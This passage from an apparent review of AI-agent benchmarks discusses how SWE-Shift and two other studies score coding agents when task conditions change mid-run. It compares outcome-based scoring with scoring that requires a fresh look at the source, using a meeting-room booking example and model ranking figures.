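The credit for finishing early makes little difference to the results. Multiplying CRR by the Clean rate gives the share of pairs in which the agent succeeded in both the Clean and Shifted runs, and subtracting this share from PSR leaves the credit. The credit is under one percentage point for every system and highest for Claude Fable 5.1, at about 0.7. It can still have odd effects in a close comparison, as with MiniMax-M3, whose PSR (6.20%) is higher than its Shifted rate (5.97%).

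More importantly, this rule excludes changes made after a repair is finished. If a colleague's edit breaks the repair an hour later, the user has the same problem as the team that loses its room on Wednesday, but SWE-Shift can't measure whether an agent would notice.

### Should looking again earn credit?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should get credit for checking or only for the result. An agent fails SWE-Shift if it doesn't check again, however good its code is. Kadu and colleagues score only what the agent commits and record return visits to the source separately. Zeng and colleagues base half the score on the outcome and half on the agent's response, which includes re-verification.

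Applied to the earlier example of the lost room and the lunch order, the three approaches would treat the same behaviour quite differently. Suppose someone tells each agent that the team has lost room A, and the evaluator wants the agent to reread room B's calendar before booking:

| What the agent does | Fresh look required | Outcome only | Half response, half outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads room B's calendar and repairs everything | Pass | Pass | 100 |
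| Relies on an old reading that is still right, and repairs everything | Fail | Pass | 87.5 |
| Rereads the calendar, then changes nothing | Fail | Fail | 37.5 |

The argument for requiring the agent to look is that users can't rely on luck, and the second agent would have failed if another team had taken room B. Final tests can also miss damage, as the original tests did in the Django case. Zeng and colleagues point out that a later repair can correct the final state without undoing an earlier side effect.

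Kadu and colleagues note, however, that an agent can succeed without returning to the source if the application has already supplied the current value, and that an agent can return to the source and still fail. An agent can also easily make a required observation without using what it finds. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the fresh-observation check in more than half of its 20 failures after a change. SWE-Shift also requires the observation to come before the agent's first edit, so it would fail an agent that edits, checks, finds a problem and corrects it. Acting before checking is dangerous when making a payment but usually harmless when drafting code.

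A required process also depends on the evaluator having thought of every reasonable way to do the job. Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation that the people who write their contracts may leave out valid responses. The choice of score can also change which agent looks best. Of their nine agents, Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third on the combined score but seventh on completed tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth on the combined score but third on completed tasks. The rankings differ partly because the combined score covers only the response to one report, not the whole task.

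Scoring outcomes seems the better default when the evaluator can vary the test. If room B is free in half the runs and taken in the other half, an agent that never checks will fail about half the time, even without a rule requiring it to check. The evaluator can still record whether each agent checked, to help explain its failures. Requiring a check makes more sense when the user has asked for one, or when a wrong guess would do harm that the test can't detect or the agent can't undo.

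In the detailed SWE-Shift cases, dropping the fresh-observation check alone would not have turned any of the 20 failures after a change into a success, because each run failed at least one other check.
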